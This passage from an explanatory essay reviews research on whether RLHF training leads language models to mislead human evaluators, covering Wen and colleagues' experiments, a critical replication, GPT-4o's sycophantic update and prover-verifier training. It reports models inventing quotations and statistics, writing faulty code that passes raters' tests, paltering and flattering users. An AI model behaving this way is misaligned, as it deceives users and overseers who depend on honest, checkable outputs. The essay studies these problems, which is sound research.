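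Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions chose the wrong option, that publishers' funds would increase. The untrained model argued in general terms, while the trained one invented a quotation citing billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. A rater agreed because of the statistics, although gains to a whole economy are weak evidence about publishers' income.

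The trained model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that the words appeared in the passage wasn't enough to catch the error. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

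Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, even though the model had never seen them. One program passed four tests and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's faulty programs also had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions (small named parts that a reader can check separately). Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

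Raters often looked first for lines that might crash on unusual inputs. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a ticket seller could give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program used data from the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and raters spotted this. The trained model's program included that check where it used data from two customers back. It passed five of the rater's tests but was still wrong.

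These examples fit the selection argument well, since the visible faults became rarer and the hidden ones remained. But Wen and colleagues took the examples from raters' comments and did not report how often each kind of error occurred before and after training. So the evidence that the miss rate rose is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

### Objections and a failed replication

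Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their raters' ability and that other tasks might give different results. The time limits also matter, since few people can read 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, in three minutes, and raters had to search the passage for the relevant part. Larger models might also respond differently to training on ratings, because they can score well by getting more answers right.

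A different objection applies to the programming experiment, which rewarded the model for passing two simple tests and did not train it on actual ratings. A model rewarded this way will naturally learn to write programs that pass simple tests, so the result is partly built into the design. But the raters did write their own tests, and the reward resembled their verdicts, so the experiment shows what could happen if ratings amount to a couple of quick tests.

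The most serious criticism concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, examined the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two options, and the answer and argument from the model being trained, but not the passage. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of these shortened training passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

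Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training with the general reward and the original code. The reward rose while correctness fell slightly, as in the original experiment. The trained model also chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so it had apparently learned to guess and then defend the guess.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or instructions was enough to stop this decline, and access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement.

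They had enough computing power to study only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that the training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately included the reward model's flaws to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and that they never rewarded the model for deceiving people. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. A commenter on the post objected that the original paper had presented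 its method as standard practice, and that researchers citing it had understood it that way.

The critics say the paper never mentions the missing passage. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily take the omission for an abbreviation.

The reply is right that hurried raters see only part of a long text, but a reward model that has no access to it is a much worse judge. The raters' verdicts were right 57% to 59% of the time before RLHF, so their ratings contained some information about correctness that the reward model could not check. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that training against a judge that can't check the facts produces arguments people believe, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which raters check some of the facts.

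The failed replication doesn't refute the selection argument either. If that argument is right, there should be fewer errors in total, but people should miss a larger share of those that remain. After the fixes, the model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people found those errors harder to catch.

### Evidence from 2025 and later

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, that made it extremely sycophantic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model replying "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. The update shows that training can make a fault more common in a large commercial model.

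This case is less useful as evidence that faults become harder to see, because users and journalists noticed the flattery, even if the person receiving it might not have. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the known cases in commercial products came from training on users' reactions, which differ from paid raters' verdicts. A user who clicks a thumbs-up usually hasn't been told to check anything.

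*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language before and after RLHF. On marketplace tasks, unverified claims increased by 55.6% and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) by 57.8%. Evaluators were also more satisfied with the answers. On two other sets of tasks, various kinds of misleading language increased by only about 4% to 10%. Paltering resembles the context errors that basketball raters often overlooked, so more of it could raise the miss rate, but these figures measure the models' language, not what raters missed.

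None of these studies repeated Wen and colleagues' human test on a larger model trained on real ratings. That would require raters to judge wrong answers the model gave to the same questions before and after training, with enough answers to compare kinds of error.

### Rewards from tests and AI judges

Developers can avoid raters' misses by rewarding correctness directly where an answer key or a full set of tests exists. Wen and colleagues tried this on the programming and reading tasks and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the miss rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. In programming, raters' confidence also matched their accuracy better. In reading, training did not reward the model for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing arguments often left raters unsure.

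Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a similar problem in school mathematics. When they trained OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family and rewarded only correct final answers, the models became accurate, but people with limited time found the solutions hard to check. Rewarding correctness can therefore make errors harder to see, even when training doesn't reward persuasion.

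Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model as an AI judge and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". In both, it received the highest reward for solutions the judge rated as likely to be correct, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. They repeated this over several rounds, training the judge on solutions from earlier rounds to make it harder to mislead.

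| Training goal | What happened to people's verdicts |
|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | They became more accurate |
| Wrong and convincing | They became less accurate, as the flaws became subtler |

Training with the same judge thus helped people or misled them, depending on whether the reward also required a correct answer. In the helpful role, a convincing wrong solution could never receive a higher reward than a correct one, which removes the incentive behind the worst version of the selection argument. However, the helpful model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. This method also requires known answers, which developers don't have for much of the work they pay people to rate.

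Tests and AI judges can also leave errors hidden, such as security holes that no test checks for. In Li and colleagues' study, several AI judges favoured answers that lacked necessary qualifications. Training on such judges' verdicts would probably make these omissions more common, but this is an inference from the selection argument, since Li and colleagues did not train models on the verdicts.
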